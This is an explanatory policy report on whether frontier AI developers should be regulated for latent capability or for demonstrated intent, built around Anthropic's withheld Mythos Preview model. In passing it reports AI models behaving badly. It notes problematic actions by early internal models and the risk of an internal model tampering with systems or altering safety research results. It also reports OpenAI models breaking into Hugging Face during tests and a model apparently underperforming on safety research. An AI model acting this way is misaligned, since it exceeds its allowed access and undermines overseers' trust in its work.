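# Regulating frontier AI developers for what they could do or for what they do

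## What a developer could do and what it does

A government that wants to limit the dangers of advanced AI must decide which facts about a company make a rule apply to it. One option is latent capability, meaning what the developer could do within a stated time and budget with its models, chips, staff and knowledge, whether or not it has done so. The other is demonstrated intent, meaning the developer's purpose as shown by its acts and records, especially what it releases or uses. The choice hardly matters for most AI models, because companies build models to sell them and the strongest ones soon reach the public. It mattered in April 2026, when a company built a model with unusual attack capabilities and then did not offer it to the public.

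The company was Anthropic, an American AI developer, and the model was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of April 7, describes a general-purpose language model that surpasses all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, through a programme also called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could scan their systems and repair the flaws they found.

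Much of the evidence for the model's ability came from Anthropic. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, compared it with the company's previous best model at turning flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, or working methods of attack. The older model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits. Engineers at the company with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack overnight and had one in the morning.

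Outside tests support the same conclusion, with limits. The AI Security Institute, an arm of the British government, had built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it thinks would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the Institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in developing exploits.

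Anthropic itself decided to withhold the model. The company's *System Card* (2026), the published record of its tests on the model, attributes the decision largely to these cyber skills. A footnote adds that the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rulebook on dangerous models, did not require it. *After Mythos*, by the policy group ARI, calls the restraint responsible but voluntary, and warns that little would reliably compel the next developer with such a model to do the same.

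A regulator in April 2026 would have formed opposite impressions of Anthropic depending on whether it looked at what the model could do or at what the company had decided to do with it. The model was the strongest AI tool for breaking into computers that the Institute had tested. But the launch was cautious, and it was also useful, because Anthropic later used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it found 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity by the model's own estimate. Which impression should count depends partly on how companies make and use these models.

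### How developers make and use frontier models

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) lists seven frontier models as of May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The list includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which was available to the public, but omits Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners had already had for more than five weeks. A regulator who relies on product launches to track the frontier will lag behind it.

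Developers train models in two broad stages, both of which Anthropic used for Mythos Preview. In pretraining, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model, which repeatedly predicts what comes next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. In post-training, which includes fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the same numbers further so that the model follows instructions, works through long tasks and refuses some requests.

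Dangerous skills need not come from a separate step that regulators could identify. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to attack software. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Anthropic also used a "helpful only" version, without any safeguards, in some of its tests. A developer can therefore have a more dangerous version of a model than the one its customers use.

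The adjusted numbers are the model's weights, and for practical purposes they are the model. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Producing the weights is the expensive part, and the usual measure of the effort is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Sexton likens compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of a 2023 white paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected the compute for a frontier model to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Running one takes far less compute, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. The three expected increasingly sophisticated attempts at theft.

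Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the company that built it. A company can give access to a few partners, sell access to the public while keeping the weights on its own servers, or publish the weights, after which it cannot recall them. By this definition, Anthropic released Mythos Preview to partners but not to the general public. Many of those partners had been using it for several weeks before the April announcement.

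Internal deployment means using a model only inside the company that built it. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. It first spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage the company's systems, which it had not done with any earlier model. In a later risk assessment, Anthropic describes heavy internal use for writing code and generating data. It also explains that, even without any customers, a model with wide access inside an organisation could cause harm by tampering with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Whether a law covers internal deployment depends on its trigger, the fact that brings a company or model under the law.

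### Four kinds of trigger

Inputs are the chips, compute and money that go into a model. A rule on inputs might cover every company that uses more than a set amount of compute on a single training run. Officials can ask for that figure before the model is finished, and Sexton regards training compute as a workable proxy for the frontier. The proxy is crude, since a regulator could not have predicted from the amount of compute that the problem with Mythos Preview would be cyberattacks rather than, say, biology.

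Ability is what a model can do once it exists. A rule on ability might cover any model that can take over a simulated company network without human help. Someone has to test for that ability, and the score depends on how many tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, the tester lets the model use. The AI Security Institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and found that performance was still rising at that limit.

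Conduct is what a company does with its model. A rule on conduct might require a safety report on the day a company releases a model to the public. Anyone can observe a public release, so there should be few disputes about whether the rule applies. But the company may have been using the model internally for months before it has to report.

Purpose is what the company is trying to achieve. A rule about purpose might forbid building a model to break into other people's computers. Officials cannot observe a purpose, so they have to infer it from conduct and from records such as plans and internal messages. They judge demonstrated intent by conduct and purpose together, and latent capability by inputs and ability.

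If these four imaginary rules had been in force in 2026, the compute rule, with a low enough limit, would have applied to Mythos Preview during training, before anyone at Anthropic had used the model. The network-attack rule would have applied once a tester had run the simulation. The public-launch rule would not have applied in April. The rule about purpose would not have applied either, because Anthropic's stated aim was defence.

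Rules about capability do better on timing, but capability alone is an imprecise guide to danger, as Anthropic's next launch showed. On June 9, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, it released a newer model in two versions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the public version, Fable 5, automatically hands certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The other version, Mythos 5, has some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one model. A test of the underlying model would give both the same score, but if the safeguards hold, a member of the public could do much less harm with Fable 5 than with Mythos 5. The difference comes from Anthropic's decisions about which requests to block and who gets access.

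Events in June also showed that a decision to withhold a model settles little. Less than three months passed between "no plan" for general availability and a public model of the same class. Then, on June 12, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. The Mythos case is best read as showing that the model's ability gave a regulator reason to question Anthropic, starting well before April, and that the decision to withhold the model affected how hard the regulator then needed to press.

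### Capability multiplied by intent

Intelligence analysts have an old formula for putting the two grounds together. The American political scientist J. David Singer published it in 1958, in an article on the Cold War arms race:

$$\text{Threat perception} = \text{Estimated capability} \times \text{Estimated intent}$$

The idea predates Singer. *Rethinking Threat* (Vandepeer, 2011) traces it from British and American intelligence documents of the late 1940s through the decades since, mostly as a habit of thought and seldom as an actual calculation. The words "perception" and "estimated" matter because the formula describes how one government sees another, and that view can be mistaken.

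Because analysts multiply capability by intent, the threat is zero if either factor is zero, a point that Vandepeer quotes from the intelligence scholar Richard Betts. If they added the factors, a state with a vast arsenal and no hostile purpose would still count as a considerable threat. Multiplying also makes the effect of a change in one factor depend on the size of the other. For example, if both are scored from 0 to 1 and a rival's capability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the threat rises from 0.05 to 0.09 when its estimated intent is 0.1, but from 0.40 to 0.72 when its estimated intent is 0.8.

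A government can therefore try to remove a threat by acting on either capability or intent. Singer proposed acting on capability by transferring weapons to United Nations custody. Greenhough observes in *The origin of threat assessment* that the Cold War threat went to zero because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

Hardly anyone thought in April 2026 that Anthropic meant to attack other people's computers, so its estimated intent was close to zero, and the formula therefore puts the threat close to zero too. But Anthropic held the model back, which it would have had no reason to do if it had believed that result.

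A developer can supply the means for harm while a customer or a thief brings the hostile purpose, and a model can also do damage that nobody wanted. Anderljung and colleagues explain that this can happen because developers find it hard to specify precisely what they want a model to do and to ensure that it does it. Anthropic, for example, rated Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained, meaning the one whose behaviour best matched what the company wanted, but still recorded problematic actions by early internal versions. It added that rare lapses by such a skilled model can be very concerning.

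A more suitable calculation keeps capability, as the size of the possible harm, and replaces the developer's intent with the chance of harm by any route. That brings it close to the ordinary risk rating, probability times impact, which Greenhough sets beside Singer's formula. Take some invented figures. Over a year, let the chance of serious harm be zero from the developer's own purposes, 2 percent from customers, 1 percent from theft and 1 percent from malfunction, and let these chances be independent. The chance that at least one of them happens is

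$$1 - (1.00 \times 0.98 \times 0.99 \times 0.99) \approx 0.04$$

or about 4 percent. Good intentions have closed one route and left three open. They are still worth something, because a developer that means well will probably spend more on security and testing, which lowers the other figures. But a regulator who wants to know those figures has to examine the security and the testing, and will learn little from the company's motives.

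Vandepeer argues instead that analysts designed the formula for clearly defined states, and that it is too simple for the loose terrorist networks they later applied it to. Frontier developers are easier to deal with in that respect because they have addresses and payrolls, and a regulator can find them.

### Three older fields with the same difficulty

Officials in three other fields have long had to act on what an organisation could do, before any harm and often without good evidence of what it intends. In merger cases, a competition authority may have to judge whether a potential entrant that bought a firm in a market would otherwise have entered and competed on its own. Export controls cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, so the same machine tool may be harmless with one buyer and dangerous with another. Under nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy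 Agency uses accounting and inspections to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These safeguards apply to plants that can enrich uranium for a power station or, with the same equipment, for a bomb. None of these fields closely matches AI. An inspector can weigh uranium, whereas a thief can copy a file of model weights without removing the original. Firms enter markets deliberately, whereas an AI developer could cause harm by accident. The comparisons are still useful because officials in each field have had to spell out what they would accept as proof of capability or intent, and firms and governments have had decades to contest those standards.

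## What counts as latent capability

Almost any organisation could build a dangerous AI model if it had enough money and enough decades. Latent capability therefore means little without limits on time and budget, and a regulator who wants to use the term also has to name the actor, the task and a standard of reliability. In symbols, a developer has a latent capability for a task $T$ if

$$\max_{p \,\in\, P(A,\,t,\,b)} \Pr(\text{success at task } T \mid p) \;\ge\; r$$

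Here $A$ is the developer's present assets (its models, chips, staff and knowledge), and $P$ is the set of all plans it could carry out with them within time $t$ and budget $b$. The developer has the latent capability if its best plan would succeed with probability at least $r$.

A later deadline or a larger budget gives a company more plans to choose from without ruling any out, so its best chance of success can only rise or stay the same. With no limit on time or budget, a supermarket chain would count as having latent capability, because it could hire several hundred researchers and buy a data centre.

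A case from July 2026 shows how limits on time and budget affect what counts as a latent capability. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Human experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's list prices. Anthropic could therefore find the attack within a limit of one week and $150,000, but we don't know whether it could have done so for $10,000.

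Some developers already reason this way about their customers. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, observes that the question "what is the model capable of" is being replaced by the question of what an actor with given resources could get out of it in a given time. The definition here extends that question to the developer, which can also retrain the model or build another.

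A definition of latent capability needs a minimum success rate so that a lucky guess doesn't count. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as feasible only if the model's probability of success, under a fixed computing budget, is above a set bound. For attacks, a low bound may be right, since an attacker can often try again. Mythos Preview succeeded at a rate of 3 in 10 on the AI Security Institute's simulated network. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in four independent attempts is $1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76$.

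The regulator has to choose the time limit, and can sensibly base it on how quickly it can act. If an agency needs six months to investigate a company and issue an order, it should consider anything the company could do within six months.

### Four layers

The surest evidence that a model has a capability is that it has already used it, whether or not the public has access to the model. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs among $n$ points in a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than $n$, at most as $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ is a term that shrinks to zero. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of $n$, with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs for a fixed $\delta$ above zero. OpenAI was trying the model on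 a collection of Erdős problems, and had neither trained it specially for mathematics nor set it up to search for proofs. Once outside mathematicians had checked the proof, it was clear that OpenAI had a system capable of original mathematics, although no customer could use it.

Better instructions, added tools or a longer run may reveal more capabilities in a model without any change to its weights. In the HAWK work, one copy of the model tried to dismiss the crucial idea as infeasible, while another found out how to exploit it. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, reports that the main human contribution to Anthropic's cryptography results was urging the model not to give up. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing, and *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed test item as an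 observation rather than a diagnosis.

Outsiders can also elicit latent capabilities. Goemans and colleagues mention the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They also concede that many of the impressive demonstrations started from frontier or near-frontier models, so elicitation has so far improved strong models more than weak ones.

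The next layer consists of abilities a developer could add by training the model further with assets it already has. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) also separates this layer from elicitation, but it uses "latent" more narrowly than this report, only for abilities that prompting or steering can bring out. It calls an ability "absent" if the model needs training to acquire it. An absent ability can still matter to a regulator, because the developer may be able to add it within weeks. Suppose a developer has left papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data but still has the files. Its model may know little virology, but the developer could change that with a modest training run. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

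The outermost layer is what the organisation could build from its chips, staff and unpublished methods. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are an example. Before OpenAI released the first one in late 2024, an outsider who estimated the company's abilities from its chips alone would have missed the method. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how this made forecasting harder. Under the "scaling laws", a model's prediction error falls steadily as developers add compute and data, so officials could roughly predict ability from those inputs. Once gains also came from reasoning, officials could predict less from the inputs to pretraining.

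Each broader definition of latent capability covers more companies but relies on weaker evidence. A regulator can point to a proof or an exploit, for example, but it has to argue about what fifty researchers could do with a new cluster.

### Propensity, risk and hardware

A model's propensity is what it tends to do, which may be much less than it can do. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview at first refused to work on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, and then found a new attack on a reduced version of it almost entirely on its own. A tester who had stopped at the refusal would have wrongly concluded that the model could not do the work. Low scores can also reflect propensity. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If the cause is the model's disposition rather than its skill, those scores understate what OpenAI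 could do with it.

The two versions of Anthropic's June model showed that risk depends on safeguards and access as well as ability. Risk also depends on which systems are exposed. Anthropic found that its attack on HAWK did not affect any system in production. The same skill used against a cipher that banks rely on would be far more dangerous.

Hardware on its own is a poor proxy for capability. A firm that rents out data centres but employs nobody who has trained a large model could run other people's published models immediately, but it could not train its own frontier model within a few months. A shortage of chips does not prove weakness either. Goemans and colleagues cite a small open model, Qwen3-4B, that matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers found a better way to combine its answers.

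### Hard cases

A finished model that the developer has not released counts in full, because the developer can use it today, though outsiders may not know about it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography that it had produced with unreleased Claude models. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that one of them describes a quantum algorithm that could in theory crack the mathematics behind two US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, faster than any known method. At the sizes in use, the algorithm is far slower than existing attacks, and a panel of 21 cryptographers estimated that the number of quantum operations needed for a break has at least 302 digits. The panel thought it reasonable to expect improvements. The other three papers strengthened confidence in a slower alternative.

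Anthropic had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16, so the capability was at least two weeks old when the public heard of it. OpenAI's disproof also became public because the company announced it. Both companies had good reasons to publish, since a mathematical result is good publicity and a flaw in an encryption standard needs outside review. A developer with less reason to publicize what its model could do would have the same latent capability, but there might be no public evidence of it.

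An internal version of a model without refusal training, such as the "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview, also counts as latent capability for the developer, but not for its customers, who cannot access it. The definition therefore has to specify whose capability it describes. Deleting that version would change little, because a company that holds the weights could train the refusals out of the model.

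What counts as latent capability partway through a training run depends on the time limit. For example, a regulator might arrive on day 45 of a 90-day run that will be followed by 30 days of post-training. Under a 30-day limit, only the last saved model and whatever the developer could make from it in that time would count. Under a 90-day limit, the finished model would count too, since only 75 days of work remain. Nobody can test that model yet, so the regulator would have to rely on a forecast, and Caputo warns that models sometimes show abilities that nobody predicted.

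Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, is only partly an example of a company with a large cluster and no product, because most of the cluster is still to come. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, an analysis from autumn 2026, reports about $8 billion raised, roughly 50 employees, and no model, product or paper. It also describes SSI as comparatively short of compute so far. A launch rumoured for August did not happen. In July NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment and access to its next generation of chips, which together would raise SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. SSI expects that to take up to 12 months, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*.

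FutureSearch expects SSI to reach a frontier-class model around April 2031, without showing the public anything before then. If that is roughly right, SSI could not build one within a year but could within five. A rule that applies only after a release might never cover the company. Outsiders can learn more when SSI has a reason to let them in. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), published on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that Nvidia had rare access to SSI's secret research.

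Publishing a model's weights gives its capabilities to everybody with suitable hardware, though the developer itself gains no new capability. Safeguards trained into the model then work only if the least cooperative users cannot remove them. Goemans and colleagues call open-weight models less amenable to mitigation for this reason, and add that longer running times shrink the gap between these models and the best closed ones. A regulator should therefore assess a published model without its safeguards, and with the tools and running time that a determined outsider could obtain.

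### The argument for acting on capability

Some people in the AI industry support regulating ability. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In the summer of 2026, the US government had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while the government assessed the model's capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). The argument for such steps has four premises, and each can be disputed.

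The case for regulating developers for what they could do begins with the claim that ability precedes harm. A model cannot help anyone make a weapon until it is able to, so there is an interval in which officials can act. Critics can accept this order and still deny that anyone will notice the interval. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people to discover some of what it can do. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, which quotes him, adds that tests can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, likewise expects AI to gain abilities that nobody was considering in advance. This is a serious objection to relying on tests alone, but it has less force against the premise itself. CFG's examples of late discoveries are harmless oddities, such as ChatGPT answering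 "128" when someone asked it to repeat a user name, and the mathematical and cryptographic results of 2026 all came to light inside the companies.

The next premise is that some harm cannot be undone. Nobody can recall a pathogen that has spread, or model weights that strangers have downloaded. But the worst harms remain hypothetical, and Caputo noted in January 2025 that even advocates of regulation admitted they had not happened yet. Withholding a model can also do permanent damage, because attackers may exploit flaws that the model would have found. The premise holds best for a few abilities, notably helping people make biological weapons, and gives little support to a rule against capable models in general. Even for those abilities, governments have other tools. The US government, for example, requires researchers it funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

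The third premise is that an ability does not stay with the company that developed it. A thief needs only a copy of the weights, and once someone has worked out a good set of tools and instructions for a model, others can freely copy them. But the easier copying is, the less a government gains by restraining the original developer, since others will soon have the ability anyway. And if theft is the worry, the remedy is better security rather than limits on developers. Supporters of restraint can reply that delay is valuable when defenders use the time, as Anthropic's partners did when they repaired their software before models like Mythos Preview became common. If a government does nothing with the time, restraining developers achieves very little.

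Finally, intervention after use may come too late. In July 2026, during internal tests, OpenAI models, including one not yet released, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (余 also describes this episode). A rule that applied only from release would have missed it. Defenders of after-the-fact rules can answer that liability works in advance, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to be careful from the start and, unlike a regulator, knows its own models. CFG itself says governments should use liability, among other tools, because testing is unreliable. The argument works well for a break-in of this kind, since the victim knew whom to blame and OpenAI could afford to pay. It fails when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, or when nobody can trace the damage to a particular model.

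## What counts as demonstrated intent

Whether a company is responsible for damage often depends on what it meant or knew, and people use "intent" to mean several different things. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), a draft criminal code that many US states have partly adopted, separates these meanings. A person acts purposely if causing the harm is their conscious object, and knowingly if they are practically certain that their act will cause it. A person acts recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A person acts negligently, which the Code ranks lowest, if they fail to notice a risk they should have noticed.

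Suppose criminals use a company's model to shut down a hospital's computers. If the company built the model for them, the harm was its purpose. If its staff had read the criminals' plans and kept their account open, it probably acted with knowledge. If its testers had reported that the safeguards often failed and its managers launched the model anyway to beat a rival, it was probably reckless. A company that only thought such an attack was likely did not "know" of it in the Code's sense, but under US export rules, knowledge also includes awareness of a high probability.

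Statistical knowledge that harm will occur is too broad a test of intent. A carmaker is practically certain that some of its cars will kill people, and a developer with hundreds of millions of users can be just as sure that some of them will do harm with its model, but this doesn't mean that either company wants the harm. The main question is usually whether the risk was justified, so recklessness is the most useful of these concepts for frontier developers.

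Officials infer intent from conduct, which is often ambiguous. A company that hires thirty experts in computer attacks may be planning to sell attacks or to test its own safeguards, and the hiring looks the same from outside. A legislature can also regulate conduct regardless of motive, as it does with speed limits.

### Attributing a state of mind to a company

A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute to it the intent or knowledge of people who work there. English courts traditionally looked for a "directing mind" near the top of the company. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a supermarket chain escaped conviction over a misleading price because the fault lay with a store manager, who was too junior to count as the company. In 2023, Parliament widened the test for economic crimes to include senior managers. US federal courts go much further, and can hold a company responsible for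 what any employee does on the job if it is at least partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court even let the jury combine what different employees knew. Under Australia's federal criminal code, prosecutors can establish a company's intent by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence.

At a frontier developer, one engineer may know that a safeguard fails, another that the model can write working attacks, and a manager that the model launches on Thursday. An American court might combine what they knew and find that the company knew all three facts, while an English court might find that nobody senior enough knew them all. Because the English test depends on what senior people know, it also gives executives a reason not to ask their staff about such problems.

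Courts seldom find a document in which a company admits to bad intentions, but they can rely on other evidence. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), which concerned a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind, a California appeals court upheld punitive damages because Ford's managers knew the fuel tank was vulnerable and put off an inexpensive fix to save money. Crash tests proved that they knew of the risk, budget figures showed how little it would have cost to reduce it, and the decision to wait showed disregard. Judges also compare private files with public statements. In 2006 a US federal judge relied heavily on the tobacco companies' own papers in finding that they had set out to deceive smokers. Competition authorities use company documents similarly in merger trials.

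AI developers produce plenty of this evidence, partly through their own safety rules. The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires that the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report on the risks of the company's models, and that at least 200 employees receive an unredacted copy. If such a report described a danger that later came about, Anthropic's leaders could hardly deny having known about it. A company that never writes such reports leaves less evidence, so a law that requires proof of knowledge rewards ignorance to some extent.

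### Whether outsiders can know intentions

Courts mostly judge harm that has already happened, but a regulator who wants to prevent harm has to judge what a company will do next. Scholars of international relations have long argued about whether governments can judge what other governments will do. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014/15), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that they cannot do so with confidence. Intentions are in the heads of a few leaders, who have reasons to hide them. Outsiders have to infer them from a state's domestic character or its behaviour, and peaceful and aggressive states can look alike in both. Rosato thinks future intentions are even harder to judge, because leaders and their circumstances change.

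Other scholars put more faith in costly signals. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), argues that a state can show it is trustworthy through gestures that an untrustworthy state would find too expensive to make, and reads some of the Soviet concessions at the end of the Cold War this way. Applied to AI developers, the condition is

$$c_{\text{careful}} < B \le c_{\text{careless}}$$

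where $B$ is what a developer gains if a regulator believes it is careful, and the two $c$ terms are what the gesture costs a careful and a careless developer. If a gesture costs both of them almost nothing, both will make it and the regulator learns nothing. Rosato's argument suggests that the condition rarely holds cleanly, because a hostile state may have its own reasons for the same gesture, such as saving money on its army.

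Even when a costly signal exists, officials may not use it. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) draws on some 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study British views of Nazi Germany and the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. Political leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid personal impressions, and sometimes ignored costly signals. Neville Chamberlain, for example, came home from meeting Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. Intelligence agencies relied mostly on the adversary's weapons, which they had the staff to count and were used to counting.

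Regulators, unlike diplomats, can demand a company's files and question its staff under oath. That weakens Rosato's point about access but not his point about the future, since regulators cannot learn from last year's emails what a new chief executive will want. Yarhi-Milo's findings suggest that judgments of intent also depend on who makes them. If AI officials behave like the governments Yarhi-Milo studied, a minister will trust a persuasive chief executive, and a testing institute will infer intentions from benchmark scores.

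### What a developer's acts and records show

A release is good evidence of intent because it is hard to stage. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its own scale and a first for an OpenAI model. Two days later it began a broad release, though according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI was therefore willing to sell a model with its highest danger rating, behind safeguards it considered sufficient. It also knew those safeguards had limits, because when it tested attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. Other filters back up those refusals, but a court asking about recklessness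 would want to know what OpenAI expected to happen with the other 8.5 percent. Restricted access is weaker evidence than release, because a company can widen it at any time.

Stated aims are the easiest evidence to produce. The slogan in the Axios headline refers to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Within three months of using it, OpenAI had also proposed limiting how intelligent AI systems become. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open the exact threshold and how a developer would pass the check. The slogan appeals to customers and investors and the proposal to legislators, and OpenAI may sincerely mean both. A company that announces it wants to build superintelligence, as Safe Superintelligence does in its name, reveals a good deal about the ability it is trying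 to acquire but very little about whether it would take reckless risks to get there.

Hiring and spending should be stronger evidence of intent because they cost money, but outsiders struggle to interpret them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still had the group that assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times had reported that the company disbanded it in July, while OpenAI insisted that the team remained. A company can rename a team or move its members without changing the work, or keep the name and stop the work. Spending on computing is harder to relabel. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the monitored models. A careless developer would be reluctant to pay that for appearances, but a regulator would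 need the computing logs to check OpenAI's estimate.

### Safety frameworks and how they change

A published safety framework is a developer's most detailed statement of how it means to behave, but the developer can rewrite it. In the May 14, 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The same revision narrowed the security standard for dangerous models, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It explained that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and much less from theft by an employee.

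In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the entire industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. It still firmly promises to delay only in a few situations, for example when it has a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

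By July 8, Anthropic had amended the new policy four more times. One amendment tightened oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews. Another clarified that the threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up the work but overall progress stayed level. Amendments need the board's approval, and Anthropic may publish them on the day they take effect. The Centre for the Governance of AI concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

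OpenAI loosened its promises in April 2025. Until then, it had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may release a "High" model once it judges the safeguards sufficient. It may also adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that it admits this publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI was to halt further development of a "Critical" model until it had specified adequate safeguards. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards are not much of a commitment because they set no level of assurance.

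The halt instruction was first tested in August 2026, after OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might be Critical. That summer the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back its largest run until August 28, while smaller-scale work continued. It reported great cost and delay. A careless developer would have been tempted to skip these steps, so they count as evidence of care. But OpenAI cites both Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons for the slowdown, so it is hard to tell how much the framework contributed. OpenAI alone also decided when the safeguards were good enough. ARI mentions an earlier allegation that the company released another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without some of the safeguards that its "High" cyber rating called for.

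A regulator should therefore give a framework little weight when a company publishes it, and more each time the company follows it despite a significant disadvantage to itself. Legal duties may make promises harder to drop. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate governance framework to meet requirements in California and the European Union.

### The argument for waiting for intent or conduct

Most people who could do serious damage never do any. Pharmacists could poison their customers, and locksmiths could burgle homes. If 200 organisations could build a model that breaks into computers and two of them would misuse it, a ban based on ability would also stop the 198 harmless ones and their useful work, such as repairing security flaws.

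Conduct is also easier to prove than ability. Officials can establish the date of a sale or public release, or who wrote a message ordering staff to ignore a failed test. Measured ability depends on how hard testers tried to elicit it, and experts for the two sides could argue about that for months. The advantage is smaller for conduct inside the company, which officials rarely see.

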